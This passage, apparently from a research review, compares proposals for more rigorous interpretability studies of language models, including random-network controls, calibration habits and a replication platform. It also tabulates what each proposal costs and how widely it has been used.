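Reblitz-Richardson recommends four habits:

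- Try a measurement on known cases before relying on it.
- If the results look chaotic, check whether the same change to the model has its expected effect on a different output.
- Calculate how much data the experiment needs before running it.
- State the layer at which the measurement was made, and whether the model had already reached its decision by then.

The last of these removed most of an apparent difference between two models. The difference was 1.03 at layer 16 but 0.26 at layer 12, because one model had computed its decision before layer 16.

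Random controls also undermined an earlier finding that pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activations along a direction for harmfulness reversed 23% of its replies. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with pushes of two fixed sizes, the harmfulness direction reversed no replies, while pushes of the same sizes along the most disruptive random directions reversed more than 60%.

Lan and colleagues focus more on who does the checking. They propose a public platform for replications, negative results and small corrections, which are now scattered across chat servers and social media. Researchers would turn the recurring lessons into guidelines, much as biologists agreed on the minimum details to report about microarray experiments. Software would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, and alert the claim's followers if any of these proved false. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines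 to stay minimal, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

### What the standards cost and who uses them

Under all the proposals, a researcher should state a claim precisely enough that it could be proved wrong, compare it with specific alternatives and test it under new conditions. The proposals differ mainly in the work they require.

| Proposal | Main cost | Use so far |
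|---|---|---|
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Repeating the method on random networks | Three probing experiments in the paper |
| Shi and colleagues | Running many random circuits | Six circuits, with public software |
| Joshi and colleagues | Experiments that change the model, not just observe it | A proposal |
| Lee and colleagues | Finding inputs on which rival readings disagree | A proposal |
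| Reblitz-Richardson | Control measurements for each method and model | One research programme, on four models |
| Lan and colleagues | Reviewers' time and a platform to maintain | No users yet |

The calibration habits have had the most practical use, but the evidence for them is narrow. Reblitz-Richardson found each of the six failures in only one or two of the four models, and no outside group has replicated the work. Individual parts of the other proposals, especially comparisons with random networks, already appear in many studies, but researchers choose whether to include them. Lan and colleagues note that the field has no auditing standard that is both widely accepted and consistently enforced.
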